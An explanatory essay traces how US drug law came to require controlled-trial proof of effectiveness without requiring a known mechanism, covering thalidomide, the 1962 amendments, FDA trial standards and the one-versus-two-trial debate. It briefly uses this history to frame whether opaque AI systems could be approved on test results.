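# Drug approval without a known mechanism, and what it implies for approving AI

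## How American drug law came to require proof that a drug works

In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must prove, usually through years of testing, that the drug works and is acceptably safe, but it does not have to explain how the drug works. The FDA regularly approves drugs whose action nobody can explain, such as lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. Some people now cite this practice as a precedent for artificial intelligence. They argue that a regulator could also approve an AI system that nobody understands, provided the system passes comparably rigorous tests.

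Whether the argument holds depends on what American drug law requires and why. The law has required proof that a drug works since 1962, and Congress arrived at that requirement indirectly.

### The basic terms

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of biological events by which it produces its effect. It often begins when the drug binds to a protein in the body, and it ends with a change the patient notices, such as less pain. Researchers may know the whole chain, part of it, or none of it.

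Effectiveness and safety are separate. A drug is effective if it does what its maker claims, and safe if the harm it causes is acceptable. A sugar pill is safe but not effective, while many cancer drugs are effective but dangerous. Since nearly every drug harms some people, regulators in practice weigh the harm against the benefit.

The usual way to establish effectiveness is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly divide patients into groups, give one group the drug and the other a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing medicine, and compare the results. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, severity of illness and even things that nobody thought to measure. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes cannot bias what they report. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients recover on the drug and 40 of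 100 on the placebo. The drug's estimated effect is the difference, 20 percentage points, and statisticians can calculate how often a gap that large would occur by chance if the drug did nothing. This calculation doesn't involve the drug's biology, so a trial can show that a drug works while its mechanism remains unknown.

To seek approval, a company files a new drug application containing trial results, animal studies, and chemistry and manufacturing data. The FDA approves the drug for a stated indication, meaning the disease or use for which the company may market it. The FDA also approves the drug's label, the prescribing information that tells doctors about its uses, doses and risks.

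### From labeling to safety, 1906 to 1938

The first federal drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned adulterated and misbranded drugs. Companies could sell a product without first submitting anything to the government. The government had to prove that a drug's labeling was false and misleading before it could take the drug off the market (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

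In 1910 the government seized a large quantity of Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, a worthless product, but the Supreme Court then ruled that the act did not cover false claims of effectiveness. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false therapeutic claims intended to defraud the buyer. Prosecutors now had to prove that the seller knew his product was useless. They failed, for example, against a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh who promoted Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The jury found for the salesman even though the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken Banbar.

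A bill to replace the 1906 act reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled until a mass poisoning revived it. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) describes how the poisoning happened. Several companies sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as capsules and tablets. The S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted a liquid version, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, which made up 72 percent of the mixture. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance. Massengill shipped 240 gallons, and by Akst's count 105 people died, 34 of them children (Meadows gives 107 deaths). The bottles contained exactly what the company had declared. Its only offense was calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol, and the FDA used that technicality to seize the remaining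 stock.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in June 1938 and required manufacturers, for the first time, to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days of receiving an application, the drug could go on sale. The agency had received 13,000 applications by 1962, according to *Part III* of the FDA's official history.

The 1938 act did not explicitly require that a drug work. John Swann, the FDA's historian, says in the agency's interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that officials sometimes got around this by reasoning that a particular drug could not be safe unless it was effective. They refused a cancer drug named Hepasyn on that ground in 1955, because other useful treatments existed and a patient who relied on an ineffective one stood to lose a great deal. But officials made this argument case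 by case, and they had no general rule to enforce.

### Kefauver's hearings

The push for a general rule came out of an inquiry into drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which began taking testimony in late 1959. In opening remarks reproduced in KFF Health News' *Talk About Déjà Vu*, he said the subcommittee had received many letters from citizens who had trouble buying their medicines.

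Time's *Drugs* describes the opening sessions, at which Kefauver's staff presented a chart on prednisolone, an arthritis drug. The Schering company charged druggists $17.90 for 100 tablets but spent only $1.57 to buy the drug from another manufacturer and bottle it. Schering's president protested that the chart left out research, administration, taxes and selling, and put the real cost at $12.30.

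The question of effectiveness came up indirectly in the Senate hearings. Swann recalls that a former company executive complained to the senators about questionable advertising, then added that some of the products just did not work. Louis Lasagna, the head of clinical pharmacology at Johns Hopkins, testified that many new drugs were inferior to the ones they replaced. The FDA official Robert Temple told Meadows that other pharmacologists explained to the subcommittee how a well-controlled study differed from the typical drug study of the day.

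Kefauver put all of this into one bill in 1961, S. 1552. According to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), the bill would have required companies to license new drugs to competitors after three years for an eight percent fee, and to prove that new compounds were better than older ones. It would also have given the FDA power over effectiveness and the truth of advertising claims, and required every branded drug to carry a simple generic name.

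The drug industry fought the bill as an attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association (AMA), which depended heavily on drug advertising in its journal, objected that only practicing physicians could judge whether a drug worked. One member told the senators that the final test was "extensive clinical use of that drug by large numbers of the medical community". This argument has some merit because doctors see far more patients than any trial can enroll, and those patients are sicker and more varied. But many patients recover anyway, and a doctor with no comparison group cannot tell whether the drug was responsible. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill's basic principles but doubted the patent provisions and the need for a new drug to work better than existing ones.

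As Wilkening and Swann describe the dispute, the two camps disagreed about whose observations of patients should count, and the biology of drugs played no part. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, the Kennedy administration withheld its support, and the bill made no progress.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon.

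The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. In a memoir published by the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start. Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and an animal pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application. Kelsey objected that Merrell's claims were too glowing for the evidence, which was mostly doctors' testimonials. Within the 60 days she declared the application incomplete. Merrell submitted more material, and she found it deficient again. The cycle repeated while the company pressed her to finish before Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

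Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling of the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for proof of safety, and soon also for evidence about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months. Experience with other drugs had also recently shown that the very young cannot break down chemicals as adults do. This gave her reason to ask about pregnancy, but she could not predict from it what the drug would do, and she writes that she was not necessarily thinking of missing limbs. She held the drug back because Merrell had no adequate data on its use in pregnancy. The company had studied only late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, though it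 offered to put a warning on the label.

Late in 1961 a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia, working independently, linked thalidomide to clusters of phocomelia, a rare defect in which the long bones of the limbs are stunted or absent, by noticing which mothers had taken the drug. Kelsey recalls that specialists in birth defects found the link hard to accept at first, because the damage occurred at doses that didn't harm the mother. The German firm withdrew the drug that November, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

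Thalidomide also caused some birth defects in the United States. FDA officials had believed that a few dozen investigators were testing the drug, but in April 1962 Merrell handed over a list of more than 1,000 doctors. The company had told some of them that approval was close and that they didn't need to keep careful records. By Swann's figures, these doctors had given thalidomide to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The FDA traced about ten affected births to these supplies and about seven more to drugs obtained overseas, though Kelsey did not claim that this count was complete.

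### A safety disaster and a law about effectiveness

Kefauver's staff saw that the story could help their bill and leaked it to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962. Opposition to the bill collapsed. Both houses passed a revised version unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that most of the provisions on price competition had been dropped by then, but the effectiveness requirement remained.

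Several parts of the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) plainly respond to thalidomide. The FDA must now approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, whereas previously its silence counted as permission. The government has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. It may also require animal tests before any trial in people, and signed agreements from the doctors who receive an experimental drug. Those doctors must tell patients that the drug is experimental and get their consent, although the 1962 text let them skip this where they judged it not feasible or against the patient's interests.

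The effectiveness requirement is harder to explain in this way. Under it, the government must refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that the drug has its claimed effect. Thalidomide might well have met that requirement, because it was a good sedative, and the FDA approved it decades later for other diseases. A careful trial of sleep in ordinary adults would have confirmed the benefit without revealing the harm to fetuses. The requirement came from Kefauver's hearings, but it got the votes to pass because of the thalidomide disaster.

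Still, the two concerns were related. According to an FDA history of the period, lawmakers reasoned that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. A patient who takes a useless drug bears its risks for no benefit and may forgo a treatment that works. This reasoning generalizes the Hepasyn argument. Kelsey's first objection to thalidomide, before anyone raised concerns about nerve damage or pregnancy, had also been about evidence, since she held that testimonials are poor support for any claim. The requirement for controlled studies addressed that objection.

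The requirement to prove efficacy changed the industry more than any other part of the law. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, single out the power to require proof of efficacy, rather than just safety, as the core of the law Kennedy signed. Congress also applied the standard retroactively, requiring the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938. Kelsey illustrated the change by comparing the size of applications. Merrell's application for thalidomide filled about four volumes, each the size of a big-city phone book, while a new drug application ran to 150 or 200 volumes by the time she wrote her memoir.

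### Why the question arises for AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a collection of often billions of numbers that turn an input, such as a question or an X-ray image, into an output. Its builders do not write the rules it follows. They start with random numbers, run the network on many examples, and let a computer adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the network's score. This procedure selects for performance and does not ensure that a person can understand the result. The builders can read every number in the finished model but cannot yet use them to fully explain why it gave one answer and not another, although researchers have worked out partial explanations for some models. Such a model is opaque in the same sense as lithium, because people can show that it performs well without knowing how. Anyone deciding whether to release it must therefore rely mostly on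 how it behaved in tests.

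## What the "substantial evidence" test asks and what it leaves out

The 1962 law put the test for new drugs into section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section lists the grounds on which the government must refuse an application and defines the "substantial evidence" of effectiveness that a company needs. The statute gives the decision to a cabinet secretary, but in practice the FDA makes it.

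### The grounds for refusing a drug

As the U.S. Congress enacted it, section 505(d) contains six grounds for refusal:

1. The company has not tested the drug's safety adequately "by all methods reasonably applicable".
2. The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe.
3. The manufacturing methods and controls cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
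4. The government has too little information, from the application or elsewhere, to determine whether the drug is safe.
5. There is no substantial evidence that the drug has its claimed effect under the conditions of use on the proposed label.
6. The proposed label is false or misleading in any particular.

If any of these grounds applies, the secretary "shall" refuse the application, and if none applies he "shall" approve it. He therefore cannot add grounds of his own, such as a high price, a lack of improvement over older drugs, or an unknown mechanism.

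An unknown mechanism could still matter indirectly. If a drug damaged the livers of test animals and nobody knew why, an official could argue that studying the cause was a "reasonably applicable" safety test. If a label described a mechanism the company had not established, the official could call the label misleading. But in both cases the official would have to connect the missing explanation to safety or to a false statement.

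The grounds for withdrawing an approved drug follow the same pattern. The government must withdraw approval if later experience shows that the drug is unsafe, if new information shows that substantial evidence of its effect is lacking, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. If researchers disprove the accepted explanation of how a drug works, the drug stays approved as long as the evidence of its benefit and safety still holds.

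### The definition of substantial evidence

The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Qualified experts must carry them out, and the results must allow such experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect when people use it as the label directs.

The word "clinical" means that some of the studies must involve human subjects. Laboratory and animal work alone cannot meet the standard, even if it fully explains how the drug works, apart from a narrow exception for treatments of exposure to toxic chemical, biological or nuclear substances. A company with good controlled human studies can meet the standard without explaining the drug's mechanism.

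The experts do not have to agree with one another. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), federal appeals judge Donald Russell quoted the Senate committee's explanation. The committee had considered requiring a claim to represent the preponderant view of experts, but it chose a weaker test because it expected responsible experts to differ often about drugs and did not want their differences to defeat a claim backed by proper studies. It then listed the defects that would justify rejecting a claim: studies that were inadequate or not well controlled, unqualified investigators, or a conclusion that did not follow fairly from the results. The list does not include a missing mechanism.

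The company chooses the claim it has to prove. If it claims that a drug relieves arthritis pain, it must show that patients have less pain, but not that the drug slows the disease. The company also does not have to show that the drug is better than existing treatments, because Congress did not adopt Kefauver's proposal to require this. However, the evidence must apply to the conditions of use on the label. Evidence that a drug works at one dose in adults with severe asthma does not automatically support its use at another dose or in mild cases.

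Later interpretation added the requirement that the effect be clinically meaningful, which the definition doesn't spell out. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document for companies, treats this requirement as settled and cites appeals court decisions from 1986 and 1989. A difference too small for any patient to notice would not be enough, even if a very large trial detected it. The FDA's 1998 guidance also distinguished two words that most people use interchangeably, using "efficacy" for the finding of a trial and "effectiveness" for the agency's conclusion from that finding and other data.

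Lawyers do not regard "substantial evidence" as a demanding phrase. In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod cites a former chief counsel of the agency who placed it between a "scintilla and a preponderance". The provision gets its strength from the words about study methods, which entered the bill in a last-minute compromise. Junod relies here on the journalist Richard Harris, whose account indicates that the drug industry did not fully understand what it was accepting. A government lawyer understood at once and said that the language "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'".

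### How the FDA gave the words content

Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". Testimony had made clear that a well-controlled study needed at least a control group, random assignment and precautions against bias. But in the first years, companies learned what the FDA wanted mainly from letters explaining why their applications had failed. The agency eventually wrote a definition because it had to judge thousands of old drugs as well as new ones.

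In 1966 the FDA contracted with the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Thirty expert panels examined evidence from the FDA, the manufacturers and the scientific literature, and drew on their own experience. They rated each claim for a drug as effective, probably effective, possibly effective, ineffective, "effective but" (effective with a reservation), or ineffective as a fixed combination. The last rating applied to products that combined several drugs without a substantial reason to believe each one contributed. By Junod's account, the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI), the program that carried out the findings, removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most of the old studies were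 "inadequate beyond belief". The investigators often had no written protocol and almost never had a statistical plan.

Removing the drugs was harder than rating them. A manufacturer had a right to an opportunity for a hearing before the FDA withdrew its product, and courts blocked the agency's early moves against bioflavonoids and against Panalba, a fixed combination made by Upjohn. Formal hearings on every disputed drug would have taken years. Herbert Ley, who directed the FDA's Bureau of Medicine and later became commissioner, therefore backed regulations that defined an adequate and well-controlled study. A company that could not cite at least two such studies with positive results would lose its approval without a hearing. The FDA published the rules in September 1969, but legal objections delayed them until May 1970. Under the rules, uncontrolled studies were not acceptable evidence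 of effectiveness.

The courts upheld this approach. Upjohn lost its case over Panalba in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970), and the industry's trade association failed to overturn the new rules in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Richardson* (1970). By the end of 1971 the FDA had disposed of dozens of requests for hearings and had never found that a manufacturer's data justified a hearing. In a passage Junod quotes, Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief counsel from 1971, and Richard Merrill wrote that this was because few studies from before 1962 could meet the new requirements and the FDA had started with the easiest targets.

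A harder case was Lutrexin, which obstetricians used against premature labor. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning had held an approval for it since 1952. The expert panel rated it "possibly effective", and the company submitted several studies by specialists whose qualifications nobody questioned. The FDA rejected the studies and withdrew the drug without a hearing. It objected that some reports did not say how the investigators had chosen their patients, whether the women were taking other medicines, or how the investigators had ruled out chance. In one study, the agency saw no proof that the women had been in premature labor. None of the objections Russell lists concerned how Lutrexin acted in the body.

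Russell's court reversed the withdrawal in 1972. He noted that a former director of the FDA's Bureau of Medicine had considered the studies well controlled, and concluded that the company deserved a hearing at which the investigators could answer the criticisms. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that this company had submitted enough to justify a hearing, but it upheld the FDA's rules and its power to deny hearings to companies without adequate studies. It also let the agency reject practicing doctors' clinical impressions as proof that a drug works.

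That ruling went against the American Medical Association's position before Kefauver's subcommittee that wide use by practicing physicians was the final test of a drug. The FDA has continued to apply the stricter standard to products already in use. A notice in the Federal Register (1996) announced the withdrawal of Cyclospasmol, a drug for leg pain caused by narrowed arteries and for mental decline in dementia, because adequate and well-controlled studies had not shown that it worked for either.

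### The features of an adequate study

The current rules are in section 314.126 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010). Under this section, the purpose of a clinical investigation is to separate a drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". The regulation requires a comparison because all three influences also act on a properly chosen control group.

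Knowing a drug's mechanism cannot replace this comparison. A company might trace every step from how the drug binds to how it reduces swelling in an animal's inflamed joint, and still not know whether the patients who improved would have improved without the drug.

The regulation describes an adequate study by its design and analysis:

- The investigators state their objectives and their methods of analysis.
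- They include a control that permits a valid comparison and a numerical estimate of the effect.
- They select people who actually have the disease, or who are at risk of it if the drug is meant to prevent it.
- They assign patients to groups in a way that makes the groups comparable, ordinarily at random.
- They limit bias among patients, observers and analysts, for instance by blinding.
- They measure patients' responses by well-defined and reliable methods.
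- They analyze the results well enough to assess the drug's effect.

The drug must also be standardized in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise nobody could tell which product the results applied to. So the company must know in detail what it is giving to patients, but it does not have to know how the drug works.

Investigators can choose among five kinds of control. The 1970 rules recognized all of them except the comparison of doses.

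- With a placebo control, they compare the drug with an inactive preparation that resembles it.
- With a dose-comparison control, they compare at least two doses of the drug.
- With a no-treatment control, they leave one group untreated. This suits conditions with objective measurements and a negligible placebo effect.
- With an active control, they compare the drug with a treatment that is known to work, for example where it would harm patients to go untreated.
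- With a historical control, they compare the patients with well-documented earlier patients, or with the known course of the disease.

The FDA has stated no general preference among these designs, provided that the design is adequate to the task, but they do not all give equally strong evidence. Suppose that in an active-control trial, half the patients on a new antidepressant recover, and so do half of those on an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, and half the patients would have recovered anyway. The company must then give reasons for thinking that the older drug was effective in this trial, such as its results in earlier trials against placebo.

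Historical controls are weaker still, since the earlier patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The regulation usually reserves them for special circumstances, such as cancers with a high and predictable death rate, or drugs whose effect is self-evident, like general anesthetics. If a patient loses consciousness shortly after an injection, researchers can attribute it to the drug without a placebo group.

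A good design does not guarantee an adequate study. The FDA's 2026 draft describes a double-blind trial in which the drug's noticeable effects reveal who is taking it. If the trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, those who know they are on the drug may try harder, and the study may not be adequate. The director of the FDA's drug center may waive any of the listed criteria for a particular study if the company explains why a criterion doesn't reasonably apply and how the study will provide substantial evidence without it. Uncontrolled studies can support well-controlled ones and supply information about safety, but they cannot be the sole basis for approving a claim. The agency does not consider isolated case reports.

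### What applications must contain about mechanism

Companies nevertheless submit a good deal of information about how their drugs act, starting with the investigational new drug application, which they file before testing a drug in people. Section 312.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a description of the "pharmacological effects and mechanism(s) of action of the drug in animals". The same sentence requires information on how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and it ends with the words "if known".

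The grammar makes it unclear whether "if known" covers the mechanism or only the information that follows it. The broader reading is more plausible, because a company cannot describe a mechanism that nobody has discovered. The regulation also requires the drug's structural formula only "if known", so its drafters evidently expected gaps in basic knowledge. They made no such exception for the summary of the drug's toxic effects in animals and in laboratory tests, which the company must provide because this part of the application is meant to show that human trials would be reasonably safe.

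After the trials, the company applies to market the drug by filing a new drug application (NDA). The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires the company to name the drug's pharmacologic class, discuss the scientific rationale for the drug, and report animal and laboratory studies of its "pharmacological actions" in relation to the proposed use. A study can show an action without identifying the mechanism, for example by showing that a compound lowers blood pressure in rats when nobody knows which protein it binds to.

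For drugs against infections, however, the company must describe the biochemical basis of the drug's action on the microbe, and here the regulation does not add "if known". For every drug, the stated purpose of the technical sections is to let the FDA judge whether to approve the application or whether grounds exist under section 505(d) to refuse it. The pharmacology therefore helps reviewers apply the statutory grounds for refusal but does not add another.

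An unknown mechanism can still make approval harder to obtain. The FDA warns in its 2026 draft guidance that when scientists do not understand the disease and the drug's action well, the drug may have had a low chance of working before the trial began, and a single trial at the usual statistical threshold may then give too little protection against error. At that threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. Suppose, for illustration, that companies test 1,000 drugs in trials that detect 90 percent of the effective ones. If 500 are effective, 450 of these will pass along with 12 or 13 useless ones, so fewer than 3 percent of the drugs that pass are useless. If only 100 are effective, 90 of these will pass along with 22 or 23 useless ones, and the useless share rises to 20 percent. This is why a reviewer might want a stricter threshold for a drug that nobody can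 explain. The FDA proposes a stricter threshold in such cases and does not suggest refusing the drug.

### Why Congress left mechanism out

Witnesses at Kefauver's hearings complained that drugs were poorly tested. Louis Lasagna told the senators that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". He also called it reprehensible for companies to test a drug's toxicity in humans before testing it in other animals. A former medical director of Squibb acknowledged that research produces many failures, but said the trouble with drug makers was that "they market so many of their failures". William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled years later that applications of the time contained reports from physicians who had received samples from a company doctor. A physician would write that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine.

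Better studies would answer each of these complaints. Junod covers the testimony and the late bargaining over the wording, and mentions no proposal to make companies explain how their drugs work. The record shows what the senators wanted to stop, but not why they didn't require companies to show a mechanism. Perhaps nobody thought of it. Any further explanation is an inference, though some are better supported than others.

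Junod, citing the historian Harry Marks, reports that regulators took many of their rules of evidence from medical reformers of the early twentieth century. The reformers distrusted personal judgment and wanted standardized comparisons instead. From the 1920s, researchers organized "cooperative investigations" across many patients to overcome the errors of individual doctors working alone. The reformers valued biological explanation but did not insist on it. The American Medical Association's drug council, which evaluated products from 1905, eagerly sought evidence that a drug affected the cause or course of a disease, but it also gave its seal to drugs that only relieved symptoms.

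Junod, drawing on the work of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, documents that FDA officials were already weighing a drug's possible harm against its benefit in the 1950s, as in the Hepasyn case. An official can do this without knowing what causes the harm or the benefit.

More direct testimony comes from William Beaver, the Georgetown University pharmacologist credited with drafting the first regulatory definition of a well-controlled study. In an affidavit for the trade association's lawsuit, he wrote that discoveries come from the animal laboratory, from chance or from an acute doctor at the bedside. The purpose of the controlled trial, he argued, is to separate the few real advances from a "legion of false leads". On this view, biological reasoning helps scientists find drugs, and the trial then tests whether the drugs work. The affidavit is good evidence of Beaver's own view,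 but he wrote it years after Congress voted, so it cannot establish what the senators intended.

Practicality probably mattered too. By 1962 researchers knew how to run a controlled trial. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues had published a randomized trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1948. Many researchers still worked without controls (one expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group), but a company could learn the method. There was no comparable procedure for finding a mechanism, and a company might search for decades without success, as the case of lithium illustrates.

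The Senate committee's explanation of "substantial evidence" shows that it expected qualified experts to disagree about whether drugs worked. It chose a standard that a well-supported claim could meet despite their disagreement. This suggests that requiring a mechanism would have given the dissenters another reason to object, because scientists can agree that patients get better on a drug while disagreeing about why.

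## How many trials are enough

The definition of substantial evidence calls for "investigations" in the plural but doesn't say how many. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean at least two pivotal trials, the trials that provide an application's main evidence of effectiveness. It set the same minimum for old drugs around 1970.

Requiring two trials was a convention, and the FDA made exceptions. Since 1997 the law has expressly let the agency accept one trial together with other evidence, and most new drugs now reach the market that way. In 2026 two of the agency's leaders announced that one trial would be the norm. How much a regulator loses by giving up the second trial depends on how likely the drug was to work before testing. Knowing the drug's mechanism can help the regulator judge that likelihood.

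### What a second trial adds

A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold (a one-sided 0.025, where "one-sided" means that only luck in the drug's favor counts). Its chance of passing two independent trials is 1 in 1,600 (40 times 40).

As in the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, the chance that a drug that passes works depends on how many of the candidates work. It also depends on the trial's power, which is the probability that it detects an effective drug. Suppose companies test 10,000 candidates, 30 percent of which work, in trials with 90 percent power. Then 2,700 of the 3,000 effective drugs and 175 of the 7,000 useless ones pass a single trial, so about 94 percent of the drugs that pass work. The table repeats the calculation for two trials, and for a field in which only 5 percent of candidates work.

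| Share of candidates that work | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Chance that a drug that passes works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | One | 2,700 | 175 | 94% |
| 30% | Two | 2,430 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 5% | One | 450 | 238 | 65% |
| 5% | Two | 405 | 6 | 98.6% |

A single trial gives a fairly trustworthy answer when 30 percent of candidate drugs work. If only 5 percent work, more than a third of the drugs that pass one trial are useless, and a second trial removes nearly all of those. Nobody knows what share of candidates work, though it surely differs between fields. It is presumably low for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where many promising drugs have failed.

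The figure of 1 in 1,600 accounts only for chance. Two trials with the same defect, such as side effects that reveal who is taking the drug, can both give misleading results. But a second trial protects against errors specific to the first, such as careless record-keeping at one hospital, if other investigators run it elsewhere.

One very large trial across many hospitals can provide much of the same protection as two ordinary trials. If the company also sets the threshold at 1 in 1,600, the single trial guards against luck equally well. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes former FDA commissioner Robert Califf as saying that many of his own large heart disease trials essentially met the statistical criteria behind the two-trial rule.

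### When biology can stand in for a trial

The calculation is simpler in odds. If 5 percent of candidates work, the odds that a given candidate works are 1 to 19. An effective drug passes a trial 90 percent of the time and a useless one 2.5 percent of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds by 36. After one pass the odds are 36 to 19, a probability of about 65 percent. After two they are 1,296 to 19, or 98.6 percent.

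Other evidence changes the odds in the same way. Suppose laboratory work shows that a drug blocks a protein thought to drive the disease, and that 80 percent of effective candidates would do this but only 40 percent of ineffective ones (these figures are invented). The finding then doubles the odds that the drug works. For a drug that started at odds of 1 to 19, it raises the chance of effectiveness from 65 to 79 percent after one successful trial, but only from 98.6 to 99.3 percent after two. A regulator who requires two trials can therefore almost ignore mechanism when judging effectiveness, but one who accepts a single trial has good reason to ask about it.

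To replace the second trial completely, the laboratory finding would have to multiply the odds that the drug works by 36, which means it would have to be 36 times as common among effective drugs as among useless ones. Few laboratory findings are likely to be that informative, because many drugs act on their targets as intended and still do not help patients.

A reviewer could also count the same fact twice. If the company chose the drug because it blocks the protein, the starting estimate of 5 percent may already reflect this. Counting it again as confirmation would make the drug seem more likely to work than the evidence supports.

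### What the extra proof costs

A second trial also screens out some effective drugs. At 90 percent power, an effective drug passes one trial 90 percent of the time but passes both only 81 percent of the time, which is why the table shows 2,430 effective drugs instead of 2,700. A company can reduce this loss by enrolling more patients, but that takes money and time. Prasad and Makary (2026), then two of the FDA's leaders, cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* and note that such trials may take years. Meanwhile, patients whom the drug would have helped go without it. Most of them can't be identified, so this harm is harder to see than the injuries thalidomide caused in children.

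The best-known attempt to measure this kind of loss is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), in which the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law as a whole. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that no company had sold before. About 40 a year reached the American market in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, he used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with the size of the market, and projected that relationship forward. The projection showed no comparable fall, so he attributed most of the gap to the law.

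Peltzman examined whether the missing drugs were mostly useless, in which case the fall would matter little. He reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they find that it doesn't work, so if the law was keeping out useless drugs, new drugs should have sold better over time after 1962 than before. He found little sign of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved on bad ones, and estimated the net cost as roughly equal to that of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

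Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before the law took effect, and that it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy until the early 1970s. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the law caused a good part of the American decline, but the fall in Britain suggests that much of the American decline had other causes.

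FDA officials objected that Peltzman's count gave a minor variant of an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough, and that the number of important new drugs had held roughly steady. His use of sales figures is also doubtful because it assumes that doctors can tell from experience which drugs work. They had gone on prescribing many of the more than 1,000 products that the FDA later removed as ineffective. These objections suggest that Peltzman was right that the law did some harm, but that he overestimated the harm and underestimated the benefit. He also measured the effect of the whole change from the old system to the new one, so his figures do not show how much harm comes from requiring a second trial.

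### From exception to usual practice

In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act added a sentence to section 505(d) that says the FDA "may" accept one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation plus "confirmatory evidence" as substantial evidence. The FDA must first determine, "based on relevant science", that the two together are sufficient to establish effectiveness, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the agency. The sentence doesn't define "confirmatory evidence", which the company can obtain before or after the trial.

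Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Guide to FDA’s Evolving Interpretation* describes the amendment as confirming a reading of the law that the FDA already held. The timing supports this, since the FDA had issued draft guidance on relying on a single trial in the months before the new language reached Congress, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles.

The agency finished that guidance in May 1998. It allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled study with other supporting evidence. In limited circumstances, the FDA could also rely on a single robust study at many centers, if the study gave statistically strong evidence of an important benefit such as longer survival. The latter exception exists because, once a trial has shown convincingly that a drug prevents deaths, doctors could hardly justify giving a placebo to another group of dying patients to confirm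 it.

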